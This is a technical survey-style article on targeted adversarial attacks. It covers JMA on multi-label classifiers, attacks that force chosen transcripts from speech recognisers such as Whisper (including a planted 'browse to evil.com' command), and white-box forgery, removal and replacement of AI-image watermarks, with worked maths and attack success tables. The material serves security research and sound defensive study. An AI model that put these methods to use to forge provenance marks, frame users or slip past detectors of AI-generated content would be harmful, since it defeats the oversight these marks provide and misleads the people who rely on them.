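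2. **Linearise the network.** The Jacobian J is a matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the n outputs. For a small perturbation, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The shortest δ that produces a given move d is Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d, and its squared length is dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.
3. **Find the cheapest acceptable move.** The attacker has to minimise ½·dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d subject to Ad ≤ b.

The square root of dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d is a Mahalanobis distance, a length that weights directions differently. Here a move in output space is short if a small change to the pixels can produce it. The entries of JJᵀ are the dot products between the outputs' gradients, so they show which outputs share features.

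The acceptable point nearest to f(x) in Euclidean distance is therefore not always the best one. Suppose the "bicycle" logit must rise by at least 1 and the "person" logit by at least 0.2. Raising them by exactly those amounts takes a perturbation of length 1.41. A perturbation of length 1 along the gradient for "bicycle" is enough, because it raises "bicycle" by 1 and "person" by 0.8.

Tondi and colleagues solve the third step through an equivalent problem with one unknown λᵢ for each inequality:

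minimise ½·λᵀA(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ + bᵀλ subject to λ ≥ 0

This is a non-negative least-squares problem, for which fast solvers exist. The perturbation is then δ = −JᵀAᵀλ. In the bicycle example, λ is 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for "person", because the perturbation that meets the "bicycle" requirement also meets the "person" one. A multi-label classifier with n labels has 2ⁿ − 1 rival answers, but because every combination of labels is allowed, n inequalities are enough, each requiring the right sign for one logit.

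If the network were linear and pixel values had no limits, one such calculation would give the smallest possible perturbation. For a real network, the algorithm adds δ, clips the pixels to the valid range and checks whether the output decodes to the target. If it does, the algorithm runs a binary search between the new image and the previous one to find a smaller change that still works. Otherwise, it returns to the previous image, takes a short step of fixed length α in the direction of δ, and computes a new Jacobian. The method can fail if J loses full rank, which Tondi and colleagues saw occasionally in long runs.

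### JMA against the Carlini–Wagner attack

Tondi and colleagues tested each attack on 200 images with random targets, and counted a success only if the whole output matched the target. The table compares JMA with the Carlini–Wagner attack, using the multi-label version of Carlini–Wagner in the last four rows. The figures are from the preprint, *JMA* (2024), and the mean squared errors are in units of 10⁻⁵. The 20-label classifier is an Inception v3 trained on VOC2012, a collection of everyday photographs.

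| Output | JMA success | JMA error | JMA seconds | C–W success | C–W error | C–W seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 81% | 16 | 7 | 82% | 7.9 | 1,885 |
| Traffic signs, 32-bit code | 98% | 15 | 9 | 31% | 11 | 1,454 |
| CIFAR-10, 16-bit code | 100% | 11 | 3 | 99% | 16 | 340 |
| Digits, 16-bit code | 95% | 390 | 197 | 52% | 870 | 841 |
| 20 labels, about 2 changed | 100% | 0.22 | 26 | 100% | 0.63 | 470 |
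| 20 labels, 5 changed | 95% | 3.0 | 79 | 90% | 2.9 | 420 |
| 20 labels, 10 changed | 88% | 27 | 278 | 72% | 3.4 | 2,184 |
| 20 labels, all changed | 26% | 110 | 1,677 | 0% | – | – |

The reported errors only make sense as mean squared errors, although the printed formula lacks a square and so would give a root-mean-square change. On the digits, a root-mean-square change of 0.0039 would be one grey level, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed about 16 grey levels on an ordinary digit classifier. A mean squared error of 0.0039 also corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 16 grey levels.

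JMA's clearest advantage is speed. On ordinary outputs, the Carlini–Wagner attack matched JMA's success rate with half the mean squared error, but took about 250 times as long. The description of JMA as "nearly optimal" is therefore accurate for the linearised problem, but not always for the real one.

The codes offered less protection than the comparison in the text suggests. For CIFAR-10, Tondi and colleagues quote a 49% success rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which comes from the shortest run. The longest run reached 99%, so an attack from 2016 could defeat that code given a few minutes per image. The 32-bit code on traffic signs resisted Carlini–Wagner much better, but an attack designed for coded outputs succeeded on 93% of those images. That attack took about 39 minutes per image and caused slightly more distortion than JMA.

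With ten labels changed, JMA succeeded more often than the other attack but had eight times the mean squared error. Tondi and colleagues suggest that the additional images it succeeded on were harder to attack. That can't be the whole explanation, because with settings that gave both attacks a success rate of 56% to 58%, JMA's error was still larger (4.3 against 3.3). Most of the eightfold difference probably comes from the longer steps JMA took to reach a success rate of 88%.

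The ordering was different on newer networks. JMA changed ten of the 20 labels on every image for a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a CLIP-based classifier. The multi-label Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on at most 59% of images for the ResNet and 74% for the transformer, with far more distortion. The published success and distortion figures for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CLIP are identical to those for the transformer, which looks like a copying error. On MS-COCO, which has 80 labels, JMA again changed ten on every image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on at most 21%.

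An attack succeeds much less often when every label must match the target than when a partial match is enough. In the ten-label experiment on Inception v3, the Carlini–Wagner version matched 96% of the target labels on average, but matched every label on only 72% of the images. When JMA had to reverse all 20 labels, it reversed 68% of them on average and all 20 on 26% of images.

### A chosen sentence

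In speech recognition, even the number of parts varies. The recogniser has to infer how many letters a recording contains and when each one begins. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, made small changes to recordings so that DeepSpeech, a well-known recogniser at the time, transcribed them as any sentence they chose. The best earlier attack could only force phrases that sounded similar to the original.

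DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. For example, with three frames, the sequences "hhi", "hii", "_hi", "h_i" and "hi_" all become "hi", where the underscore is the blank. Each of these sequences is called an alignment of "hi".

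The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which DeepSpeech also uses in training, adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that produce the target sentence t:

L(x, t) = −log Σₐ Πᵢ yᵢ(aᵢ)

Here a runs over the alignments and yᵢ(aᵢ) is the probability of symbol aᵢ in frame i. The number of alignments grows exponentially, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently. The attacker doesn't have to decide where each letter should go, because the gradient favours whichever alignments are easiest to strengthen.

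Carlini and Wagner measured the perturbation by its loudest sample relative to the loudest sample of the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. They minimised ‖δ‖₂² + c·L(x + δ, t) under a loudness limit and lowered the limit after each success, until they could find no more solutions. As in their ℓ∞ attack on images, they didn't minimise the peak directly. They computed the gradient through the whole recogniser, including the step that converts sound to frequencies.

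The experiment used 100 recordings from the Common Voice collection, each with ten wrong sentences as targets. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, with no misspellings allowed. On average, the perturbation was 31 dB quieter than the recording, which makes its peak about 1/35 of the recording's. Each additional letter in the target made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card.

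Like cross-entropy, CTC loss keeps strengthening parts of the transcript that are already correct. If the recogniser outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the X has to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the alignment from a first successful attack, held it fixed, and gave each frame a margin loss. They also gave each frame its own weight, since some letters are harder to force than others. This reduced the mean loudness of the perturbation to −38 dB. But these recordings reliably fool only a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely symbol in each frame. A beam search, which weighs several alignments, often produces a transcript close but not identical to the target.

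The size of the perturbation needed depended heavily on the target and the starting sound. Silence was the easiest target, with perturbations below −45 dB. Forcing a sentence onto classical music required a perturbation of −20 dB, and forcing 50 letters per second, the most the recogniser can output, required −18 dB. The fast gradient sign method didn't produce chosen sentences. Surviving MP3 compression required about 15 dB more distortion, and none of the recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker.

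### Recognisers since 2018

Better recognisers were no harder to attack. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran the same kind of attack on seven networks. The attack succeeded on 66% and 91% of recordings for the two networks that used LSTMs, the recurrent design inside DeepSpeech. It succeeded every time, and with less noise, on the five newer networks, which used transformers. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the total energy of the recording with that of the perturbation, was 14 and 23 dB for the LSTMs and 32 to 40 dB for the transformers.

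OpenAI's Whisper handles ordinary background noise well. It writes its transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it, so the attacker's loss is a sum over tokens. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found the first token especially hard to force and doubled its weight. They made the English-only versions write "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 76% to 100% of recordings. The multilingual versions were more resistant, at 53% to 82%, and the largest needed more noise. Each rate is rough because it comes from only 17 recordings. The stated rule was to count only successes with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but two of the reported average ratios are below that.

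Transfer changed the most. Chosen transcripts had almost never carried over from one recogniser to another, even between two copies trained in the same way. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, computed perturbations on two surrogates that had first learned from unlabelled speech, a method called self-supervised pretraining. They tested the results on twelve other recognisers at about 30 dB:

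- Six had similar pretraining data, and between 50% and 81% of the target's words came through.
- Two had self-supervised pretraining on different data, and the figure was about 20%.
- Four had no self-supervised pretraining, and it was 6% to 8%.

These scores are measured per word, so 81% doesn't mean four-fifths of the sentences were exactly right. In a separate comparison of otherwise similar networks, transfer again depended on pretraining in both the surrogate and the target. Olivier and colleagues suggest that this kind of pretraining leads different networks to learn the same features.

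More recent attacks often play a sound before the speech instead of altering it. *Muting Whisper* (2024) uses a 0.64-second clip to make Whisper transcribe nothing, whatever follows. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, October 2026) uses clips of around a second to force a complete sentence. The clip makes the recogniser output the attacker's words and then the token that ends the transcript, so the real speech never appears. On eight recognisers that output text token by token, including six versions of Whisper, the exact sentence appeared in 84% to 99.6% of tests. Clips made to resemble a phone notification or a car horn still succeeded 89.5% of the time when played through a loudspeaker.

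These clips are not small changes to the recording, and computing them requires the recogniser's parameters, so the results don't show that faint perturbations of the speech itself have become easier to make. Loudness figures are an imperfect guide to what people hear, even for faint perturbations. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, note that speech can mask a numerically large perturbation while a small one remains audible.

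### A loss in parts and a forgiving decoder

To force a code word, label set or transcript, the attacker minimizes a loss that sums terms for its many parts, such as bits, labels, frames or tokens. CTC loss takes this form once the attacker fixes an alignment. The sum is easy to compute, but all the terms depend on the same perturbation, so a change that lowers one can raise another. The smallest perturbation that produces the target output depends on the features that the parts share.

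The decoder then discards some of the attacker's errors. A coded classifier can still output the target class when several bits are wrong, and CTC produces the target text from any alignment that reduces to it. A multi-label classifier tolerates less error because each score must be on the correct side of its threshold, although its distance from the threshold doesn't matter.

The number of possible targets also limits which methods can work. A coded classifier has only as many targets as classes, but 20 labels can be combined in about a million ways, and the transcript of one second of speech can be any of more than 10⁷⁰ strings. An attacker can't collect examples of every label combination or transcript, or train a perturbation for each in advance. LOTS, an older attack that imitates the average logits of pictures with the target labels, can't target a combination that no available picture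 has. The loss therefore has to work for any target the attacker chooses, as it must for a watermark payload.

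## How a watermark decoder reads a payload, and what depends on the reading

A watermark payload is another output with many parts, a string of m bits. One network, the encoder, hides the string in an image or recording, and a second network, the decoder, reads it back. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, trained such a pair jointly, end to end. They reasoned from adversarial examples that if a faint perturbation can make a network give a wrong label, a network should also be able to read useful information from one. Many later systems follow the same pattern of training.

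### Training the encoder and decoder together

HiDDeN's watermarking version hides 30 bits in a 128×128 colour image. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The encoder takes an image and 30 random bits. It copies the bits to every pixel position, so that it can write the payload anywhere in the picture, and outputs a slightly altered image.
2. A noise layer distorts the altered image, for example by blurring, cropping or compressing it.
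3. The decoder turns the distorted image into 30 feature maps, averages each map over the whole picture and combines the averages into 30 numbers, one per bit. Because of the averaging, it can also read a crop.
4. A third network, the adversary, estimates whether an image carries a payload.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

‖M′ − M‖₂²/m + 0.7·‖x_w − x‖₂²/n + 0.001·log(1 − A(x_w))

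M is the payload, M′ is the decoder's output, x is the original image, which has n values, and x_w is the watermarked image. A is the adversary's estimate of the probability that an image is unmarked. (The paper's text defines A as the probability that an image is marked, but its formulas only work with the definition given here.) The first term penalises misread bits, the second penalises changes to the image, and the third penalises watermarks that the adversary can detect.

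The decoder's 30 numbers are its logits. HiDDeN trains them towards 0 or 1 and rounds each to the nearer value. Later decoders are usually trained with cross-entropy on each bit, as in *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024). A positive logit then means 1 and a negative one means 0.

The encoder and a targeted attack both find a small change that makes the decoder output a chosen bit string, but the encoder does it in one pass instead of by searching. Its task is easier because training also adapts the decoder to the encoder's marks.

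Like expectation over transformation, training with simulated distortions favours marks that survive many changes to the image. When Zhu and colleagues trained without them, the decoder read only 50% of the bits correctly after JPEG compression, no better than guessing. JPEG's rounding gives no useful gradient, so they trained with a substitute that deletes most of the fine detail JPEG would discard. This raised accuracy on real JPEG files to 85%. But the more robust mark also changed the image more. In the brightness channel, the PSNR fell from 44.6 dB without simulated distortions to 33.6 dB for a model trained on all of them.

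### Marks in the starting noise

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Some watermarking systems put the payload into this starting noise. For example, each bit might fix the signs of a group of noise values while their sizes stay random. To read the payload, the decoder runs the generation process backwards from the finished image to estimate the starting noise, then checks the signs. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form, in which a secret key determines the pattern that carries the bits.

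A mark in the starting noise changes which image the model generates instead of altering a finished one, so it can leave the quality intact. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, acknowledge this advantage but choose a separate encoder and decoder for Google's image watermark. Reading a mark from the starting noise requires running the diffusion model backwards, which takes a lot of compute, and they expect to read watermarks far more often than they write them. Such a mark also depends on one model's design, whereas Google wants a single watermark for all its image generators. Cao and colleagues list SynthID among the systems that write the mark during generation, which is wrong for the image version.

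A developer can also train the payload into the image generator's own weights. An ordinary decoder then reads it.

### A bit string for every image

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a decoder returns m bits for any image, watermarked or not. Rounding turns any m numbers into m bits, and no bit string is reserved for "no watermark". HiDDeN's training also never runs the decoder on unmarked images, so it doesn't constrain the output for them. The bits are evidence of a watermark only if they resemble a payload that someone issued.

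The usual measure of resemblance is bitwise accuracy. If D(x) is the decoded string and w is an issued payload,

BA(D(x), w) = (1/m) × the number of positions where D(x) and w agree

The system treats an image as watermarked if its bitwise accuracy is at least the detection threshold τ. Forgery raises an unmarked image's bitwise accuracy to τ or more, and removal lowers a marked image's bitwise accuracy below τ.

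Suppose m is 30 and τ is 0.83. Since 0.83 × 30 is 24.9, at least 25 bits must match. If each bit of an unmarked image matches with probability ½, all 2³⁰ patterns of matches and mismatches are equally likely. The number of patterns with at most five mismatches is

142,506 + 27,405 + 4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1 = 174,437

The false-positive rate is therefore 174,437/2³⁰, or about 1.6 in 10,000.

An unmarked image matches any one payload with probability 0.000162. If a company gives each of 1,000 users a different payload, the detector has to compare the decoded string with all of them. If the matches are independent, an unmarked image matches at least one user's payload with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 15%.

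A higher threshold reduces these accidents but misses more real watermarks. The last column of the table assumes that the decoder reads each bit correctly with probability 85%, as HiDDeN did after JPEG compression, and that its errors are independent.

| Bits that must match | Chance match with one payload | Chance match with any of 1,000 | Compressed watermarked images still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
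| 25 of 30 | 1 in 6,200 | 15% | 71% |
| 26 of 30 | 1 in 34,000 | 2.9% | 52% |
| 27 of 30 | 1 in 240,000 | 0.42% | 32% |
| 28 of 30 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.04% | 15% |

A longer payload eases this conflict. With 100 bits and the same τ of 0.83, the probability of a chance match with one payload is about 7 in a trillion, so accidental matches would be rare even with a million users. About three-quarters of the compressed images would still pass. But hiding 100 bits as faintly and robustly as 30 is difficult.

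### Setting the threshold from real images

Gowal and colleagues cite evidence that decoded bits usually don't behave like fair coin flips. If the company picks its payloads at random, the calculation above is still correct on average across possible payloads, but an individual payload can match unmarked images much more often. In an extreme case, a decoder might return the same 30 bits for every unmarked image. A randomly chosen payload would then have a 1.6 in 10,000 chance of matching all unmarked images, and would otherwise match none. With 1,000 users, the system would have a 15% chance of attributing every unmarked image to one of them.

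It is safer to measure the false-positive rate on real unmarked images. SynthID-Image has a separate detection logit for whether a watermark is present, in addition to one logit per payload bit. Gowal and colleagues compare a new image's detection logit with those of n unmarked calibration images and compute

p = (1 + the number of calibration images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the system reports a watermark only when p is at most 0.001, it will falsely flag at most 0.1% of unmarked images, provided they resemble the calibration images. A stricter limit requires more data, because p can never fall below 1/(n + 1) with n calibration images. A limit of one in a million requires about a million calibration images.

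A decoder also detects more watermarks when it uses a separate detection logit than when it counts matching payload bits. Gowal and colleagues tested both methods on SynthID-O, a version available to Google's partners, using the harshest settings of 30 common image changes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the decoder detected 99.7% of the watermarks with the logit and 98.9% by counting bits. That false-positive rate would still be too high for a service that checks much of the web, since a billion unmarked images would produce a million false alarms.

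### Error correction helps the forger too

A threshold on the number of matching bits works when the system has a list of payloads to compare with, but a system that uses the payload as a record number needs every bit to be right. SynthID-O carries 136 bits, and its decoder read 99.6% of them correctly on average across image changes of ordinary strength. If the errors were independent, all 136 would be right in only 57% of images. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in a few difficult images.

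Error-correcting codes add redundancy so that the decoder can recover a message even if it misreads some bits. The code words that coded classifiers use for their classes are redundant in the same way. The encoder turns a message of k bits into a longer code word of n bits and hides the code word instead of the message. If any two code words differ in at least d positions, the decoder can correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down, by choosing the nearest code word. In the simplest example, the encoder repeats each bit three times and the decoder takes a majority vote, which corrects one error in each group of three.

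InvisMark hides a 256-bit payload consisting of a 128-bit identifier and check bits from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. After JPEG compression, the decoder read 97.7% of the bits correctly on a set of AI-generated images, and error correction recovered the whole identifier for 92.7% of them. Without the code, independent errors at that rate would leave all 128 bits intact only about 5% of the time. The longer payload changed the images somewhat more, giving a PSNR of 48 dB compared with 51 dB for a 100-bit payload.

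Error-correcting codes fail abruptly once there are too many errors. For a code in which half the bits are redundant, Zhu and colleagues estimated that the decoder recovers the full message when up to 5% of the bits are wrong, but less than a tenth of the time when 10% are wrong.

The decoder corrects a forger's mistakes in the same way as damage from compression. A standard BCH code with 255 bits, of which 131 carry the message, corrects any 18 errors, so a forger needs to get only 237 bits right. The 25-of-30 rule allows five wrong bits. The BCH code's tolerance rarely lets an unmarked image pass by accident. If the image's 255 bits were fair coin flips, they would come close enough to a valid code word only about once in ten billion tries. That low probability gives no protection against a forger, who chooses the perturbation deliberately.

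### What a false payload causes

The simplest use of a watermark is to label content as AI-made. By October 2025, Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID-Image. If someone forges such a mark on a genuine photograph, the detector will label it AI-made, and people may dismiss real evidence as fake. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) points out that forgers could also flood the detector with false positives until nobody trusts it. Forging a different kind of mark can make a fake look genuine, because some cameras and press agencies watermark authentic photographs, as the paper also notes.

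The payload can also identify the user who generated an image, or the company whose service produced it. A false payload then attributes the image to someone who had nothing to do with it. Gowal and colleagues list such false attribution among attackers' main aims, especially when the image is incriminating. A forger needs a particular person's payload to frame that person, whereas any valid payload may be enough to make a photograph look AI-made.

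The third use is to look up a provenance record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for adding a signed record of a file's origin, called a manifest, to the file's metadata. The signature reveals any later change to the record, but social media platforms often strip the metadata, and anyone can delete it. A watermark's payload can contain an identifier that leads to a copy of the record in a database. C2PA calls this link a soft binding, and Xu and colleagues designed InvisMark to provide one.

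A forged identifier leads to a genuine manifest that belongs to another image. Nobody has altered the manifest, so its signature is valid and the lookup can wrongly confirm the forged image as authentic. Forging a watermark creates false evidence of an image's origin, whereas removing one only leaves the origin unknown. Xu and colleagues consider forgery the more serious threat.

### What European rules require

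Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

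The Code, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary guide to compliance. In most cases, it calls for providers to combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark (Mondaq, *The EU's New AI Labelling Rules*). In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic had signed the Code and begun watermarking the output of its Claude models worldwide.

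The rules address forged marks much less directly than missing ones. Article 50(2) requires AI-made content to be detectable, but it doesn't explicitly require detectors to reject a forged mark on a genuine photograph. The Code goes a little further. According to the law firm PLMJ, a robust system must keep performing when someone removes, copies or modifies a mark. Copying a mark from one image to another is a kind of forgery, but PLMJ's summary doesn't mention attackers writing a new payload of their choice.

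According to PLMJ, the Code requires providers to demonstrate low error rates on varied samples of their own and other people's content. Ordinary samples reveal accidental matches but not deliberate ones, so this requirement doesn't replace a forgery test. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1.6 in 10,000 could do well on ordinary samples and still accept every forged image.

The Code is more specific about removal. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, signatories must preserve existing metadata markings where technically feasible and prohibit users from intentionally stripping them. This prohibition can deter a provider's customers, but it doesn't bind a forger who has never used the service.

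The March 2026 draft of the Code also called for a second watermark that anyone could read. It would identify the provider's detection tool and the image's metadata record, so that people could recover the record if someone stripped it from the file. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conceded in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that this public mark could not provide security guarantees.

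## Writing a chosen payload with access to the decoder

An attacker who has a watermark decoder's parameters can make it output a chosen payload in much the same way they would make a classifier output a chosen label. The gradient steps are the same, but the target payload replaces the target class, and the loss is summed over the payload's bits. The attacker doesn't need the encoder, because detection doesn't use it.

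Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) argued in *Fraternal Twins* that machine learning and watermarking researchers had unknowingly been studying the same problem in parallel. They treat a watermark detector as a classifier with two classes, marked and unmarked. In both fields, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen answer. To remove a watermark, the attacker starts from a marked image and aims for "unmarked". They treat forgery separately, as recovering the watermark pattern and adding it to other images, but it fits the same problem if the attacker starts from an unmarked image and aims for "marked". They concentrate on attackers who can only query the detector, and their two classes leave out the payload, which can take 2ᵐ values.

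An attacker may have the decoder because the provider published it so that anyone can check images, as happened with the one for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023, *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*). An attacker can also extract a decoder from an app that runs it, or get it from a partner company or employee who leaks it.

### One loss term for every bit

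Let tⱼ be +1 if the attacker wants bit j to be 1, and −1 if they want it to be 0. For a decoder that reads a positive logit zⱼ as 1, the cross-entropy loss for the whole payload is

L(x + δ, t) = Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−tⱼ·zⱼ(x + δ)))

Each term is the ordinary two-class loss for one bit. Its derivative with respect to the logit has a magnitude of 1/(1 + exp(tⱼzⱼ)), which is 0.007 for a bit that is already right with a logit 5 away from zero, and 0.993 for a bit that is wrong by the same distance. The gradient therefore comes mostly from the bits that are still wrong. The attacker runs PGD on this sum as on any other loss.

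Jiang and colleagues add a binary search for the smallest ℓ∞ budget that suffices. At each budget, they run PGD for up to 5,000 steps and stop early if the decoded string matches the target closely enough. They try a smaller budget after a match and a larger one otherwise, halving the range of possible budgets each time until it is no wider than 0.001.

Jiang and colleagues compared cross-entropy, squared difference, absolute difference and cosine similarity as losses between the decoder's outputs and the target bits. All four gave similar results, whereas the choice of loss made a large difference in Carlini and Wagner's attacks on classifiers. Jiang and colleagues attribute the similar results to their procedure, which stops as soon as the decoded string matches the target and looks for the smallest budget whatever the loss.

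### Why 2ᵐ payloads don't make the attack 2ᵐ times harder

Each bit of the payload has its own gradient, which gives the direction that would flip it. To write a 100-bit payload, the attacker therefore has 100 small problems to solve with one perturbation, instead of having to search through about 10³⁰ possible values.

With a linear decoder, it is easy to calculate how much an image must change to carry a chosen payload. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the decoder has 100 fixed patterns, called carriers, each the size of a 256×256 colour image. For each carrier, it multiplies every pixel value by the carrier's value at that position and adds up the products to get a response r. The carrier's bit is 1 if r is positive and 0 otherwise. The carriers are orthonormal, which means each has length 1 and moving the image along one carrier leaves the other responses unchanged. On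 unmarked images, the responses vary around zero with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels.

Whatever payload the attacker chooses, about half of an unmarked image's bits already match it. To flip one of the other 50, the attacker moves the image a distance |r| along its carrier, which brings the response to zero, and then very slightly farther. The moves are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up:

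‖δ‖₂ ≈ √(50 × 50²) ≈ 354

Spread over 196,608 values, this is a root-mean-square change of 0.8 grey levels, or a PSNR of 50 dB.

For m bits, the perturbation's length is 50·√(m/2). Doubling the payload from 100 to 200 bits squares the number of possible payloads, but it increases the length only from 354 to 500 and lowers the PSNR by 3 dB.

A forger who only has to pass a detection threshold can change the image much less, because they can flip only the bits with the smallest responses. In the table, the first two thresholds are the lowest that keep chance matches under the stated rate. In the last row, every response must be at least 25 grey levels on the correct side of zero, so that small later changes to the image don't undo the forgery.

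| What the decoder must read | Length of δ | Root-mean-square change in grey levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 of 100 bits (1% false positives) | 37 | 0.08 | 70 dB |
| 74 of 100 bits (one in a million) | 91 | 0.21 | 62 dB |
| All 100 bits | 354 | 0.80 | 50 dB |
| All 100 bits with a margin | 510 | 1.15 | 47 dB |

Writing an exact payload requires a perturbation about ten times as strong as the one needed to trigger a detection at a 1% false-positive rate. An experiment that counts only detections can therefore badly underestimate the perturbation needed to write a particular identifier.

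Real decoders are not linear, and the gradients of their bits can overlap. As with the "person" and "bicycle" labels, a payload that goes against the overlap then needs a larger perturbation than the formula gives, and one that follows it needs a smaller one. The square-root growth also requires enough dimensions for the carriers to be orthogonal, and an image with 196,608 values can't hold more than 196,608 orthonormal patterns.

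### Forgery, removal and replacement

In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024) define removal as maximising the distance between the payload w and the decoded string, and forgery as minimising it. Gong (2023) calls forgery "technically the same" as removal in the lecture slides *Evaluating the Robustness of Watermark-based Detection of AI-generated Content*.

Forging a watermark and removing one take nearly the same computation, but a forger has far fewer acceptable outputs. Under the rule that requires at least 25 of 30 bits to match, only about one string in 6,200 counts as a match with a given payload. A forger has to produce one of these strings, whereas an attacker removing the watermark can produce almost any other string. Forgery therefore resembles a targeted attack, and removal resembles an untargeted one.

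The forger also needs a valid payload, which is usually easy to get with access to the decoder. To frame someone, the forger can run the decoder on an image that person generated and published, and use the string it returns as the target. If the provider gives all its images the same payload, one image from the service is enough. If the system's error-correcting code is public, the forger can instead choose a new identifier, compute its check bits, and use the full code word as the target.

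The third possibility is to replace one user's payload with another's, which combines removal and forgery in one perturbation. This can require a larger change than forging on an unmarked image, because the encoder has pushed the bits away from zero. Suppose the encoder in the linear illustration moves every response to exactly 100 grey levels on the payload's side. This change has length about 1,118, or a PSNR of 40 dB. A different random payload disagrees in about 50 bits, and the attacker has to move each of them by 100, so replacement needs a length of 707, or 44 dB. The attacker can therefore overwrite the mark with a smaller change than the encoder needed to write it, though the new payload then has no margin.

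### Aiming removal at a random string

Jiang and colleagues show that flipping every bit is a mistake when trying to remove a watermark. An unmarked image matches about half the bits of any payload, so an image that matches almost none of them is as suspicious as one that matches nearly all. Taken literally, the definition by Yang and colleagues leads to this mistake, because flipping every bit of w gives the string farthest from it.

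A double-tail detector flags an image if its bitwise accuracy is above τ or below 1 − τ. It always catches an attack that flips every bit, which a detector that checks only for high accuracy always misses. The second check doubles the false positive rate at a given τ, but raising τ slightly makes up for this. With 256 bits and a limit of one false positive in 10,000, τ rises from 0.613 to 0.621.

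The attacker should instead make the image match about half of the true payload. Someone who has only the decoder may not know that payload, since the decoder can make errors when reading the marked image. Jiang and colleagues solve this by drawing a target string at random, so that each bit agrees with the true payload with probability ½, whatever that payload is. If the attacker writes the random string exactly, the detector flags the image no more often than it would an unmarked one. For 30 bits and a τ of 0.83, this is about 3 times in 10,000.

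A random target also requires a smaller change than flipping every bit, as Jiang and colleagues confirmed in their measurements. In the linear illustration, the attacker flips about 50 bits instead of 100, which shortens the perturbation from 1,000 to 707. An attacker who faces a one-sided detector and knows both the payload and the threshold could make an even smaller change by flipping just enough bits to fall below τ. Jiang and colleagues wanted one altered image to evade detectors with any threshold above 0.5.

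Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 128×128 images with two neural watermarks, HiDDeN with 30 bits and UDH with 256. Evasion rates were close to the theoretical predictions on all three image collections. Ordinary processing, such as blurring or JPEG compression, had to change the images much more to evade detection as often. When limited to changes no larger than the method's, it never evaded detection.

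### Six watermarks forged within a few steps

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of white-box forgery, comparing a new watermarking scheme with six existing ones. TrustMark, InvisMark and HiDDeN add a mark to a finished image, Stable Signature trains it into the generator, and RingID and WIND put it in the starting noise. The attacker had full access to each detector and ran up to 150 PGD steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Ko and Kim set each detector's threshold so that 1% of unmarked images would pass, and counted an attack as successful as soon as the score reached it.

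Every attack on the six existing schemes succeeded. The last column of the table converts the average PSNR into a root-mean-square change.

| Watermark | Forged | Mean steps to acceptance | Mean PSNR | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RingID | 100% | 2.3 | 74.5 dB | 0.05 |
| TrustMark | 100% | 2.4 | 75.7 dB | 0.04 |
| InvisMark | 100% | 3.1 | 72.7 dB | 0.06 |
| Stable Signature | 100% | 5.4 | 65.9 dB | 0.13 |
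| HiDDeN | 100% | 8.1 | 63.0 dB | 0.18 |
| WIND | 100% | 22.2 | 55.8 dB | 0.42 |

WIND probably took longest partly because its detection score is hard to differentiate. Ko and Kim optimised a substitute score based on Fourier patterns and used the real detector only to check for success. They also repeated the experiment for TrustMark and InvisMark on 100 larger images (1024×1024) generated by SDXL. Both attacks again succeeded every time, after an average of 2.8 steps for TrustMark and 3.8 for InvisMark.

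These results show that an attacker can use a detector's gradients to reach its threshold quickly. They are much weaker evidence that one can write a chosen payload, because the threshold is so low. By the chance calculation, a 100-bit decoder with a 1% false-positive rate accepts an image once 63 bits match, 13 more than an unmarked image typically has.

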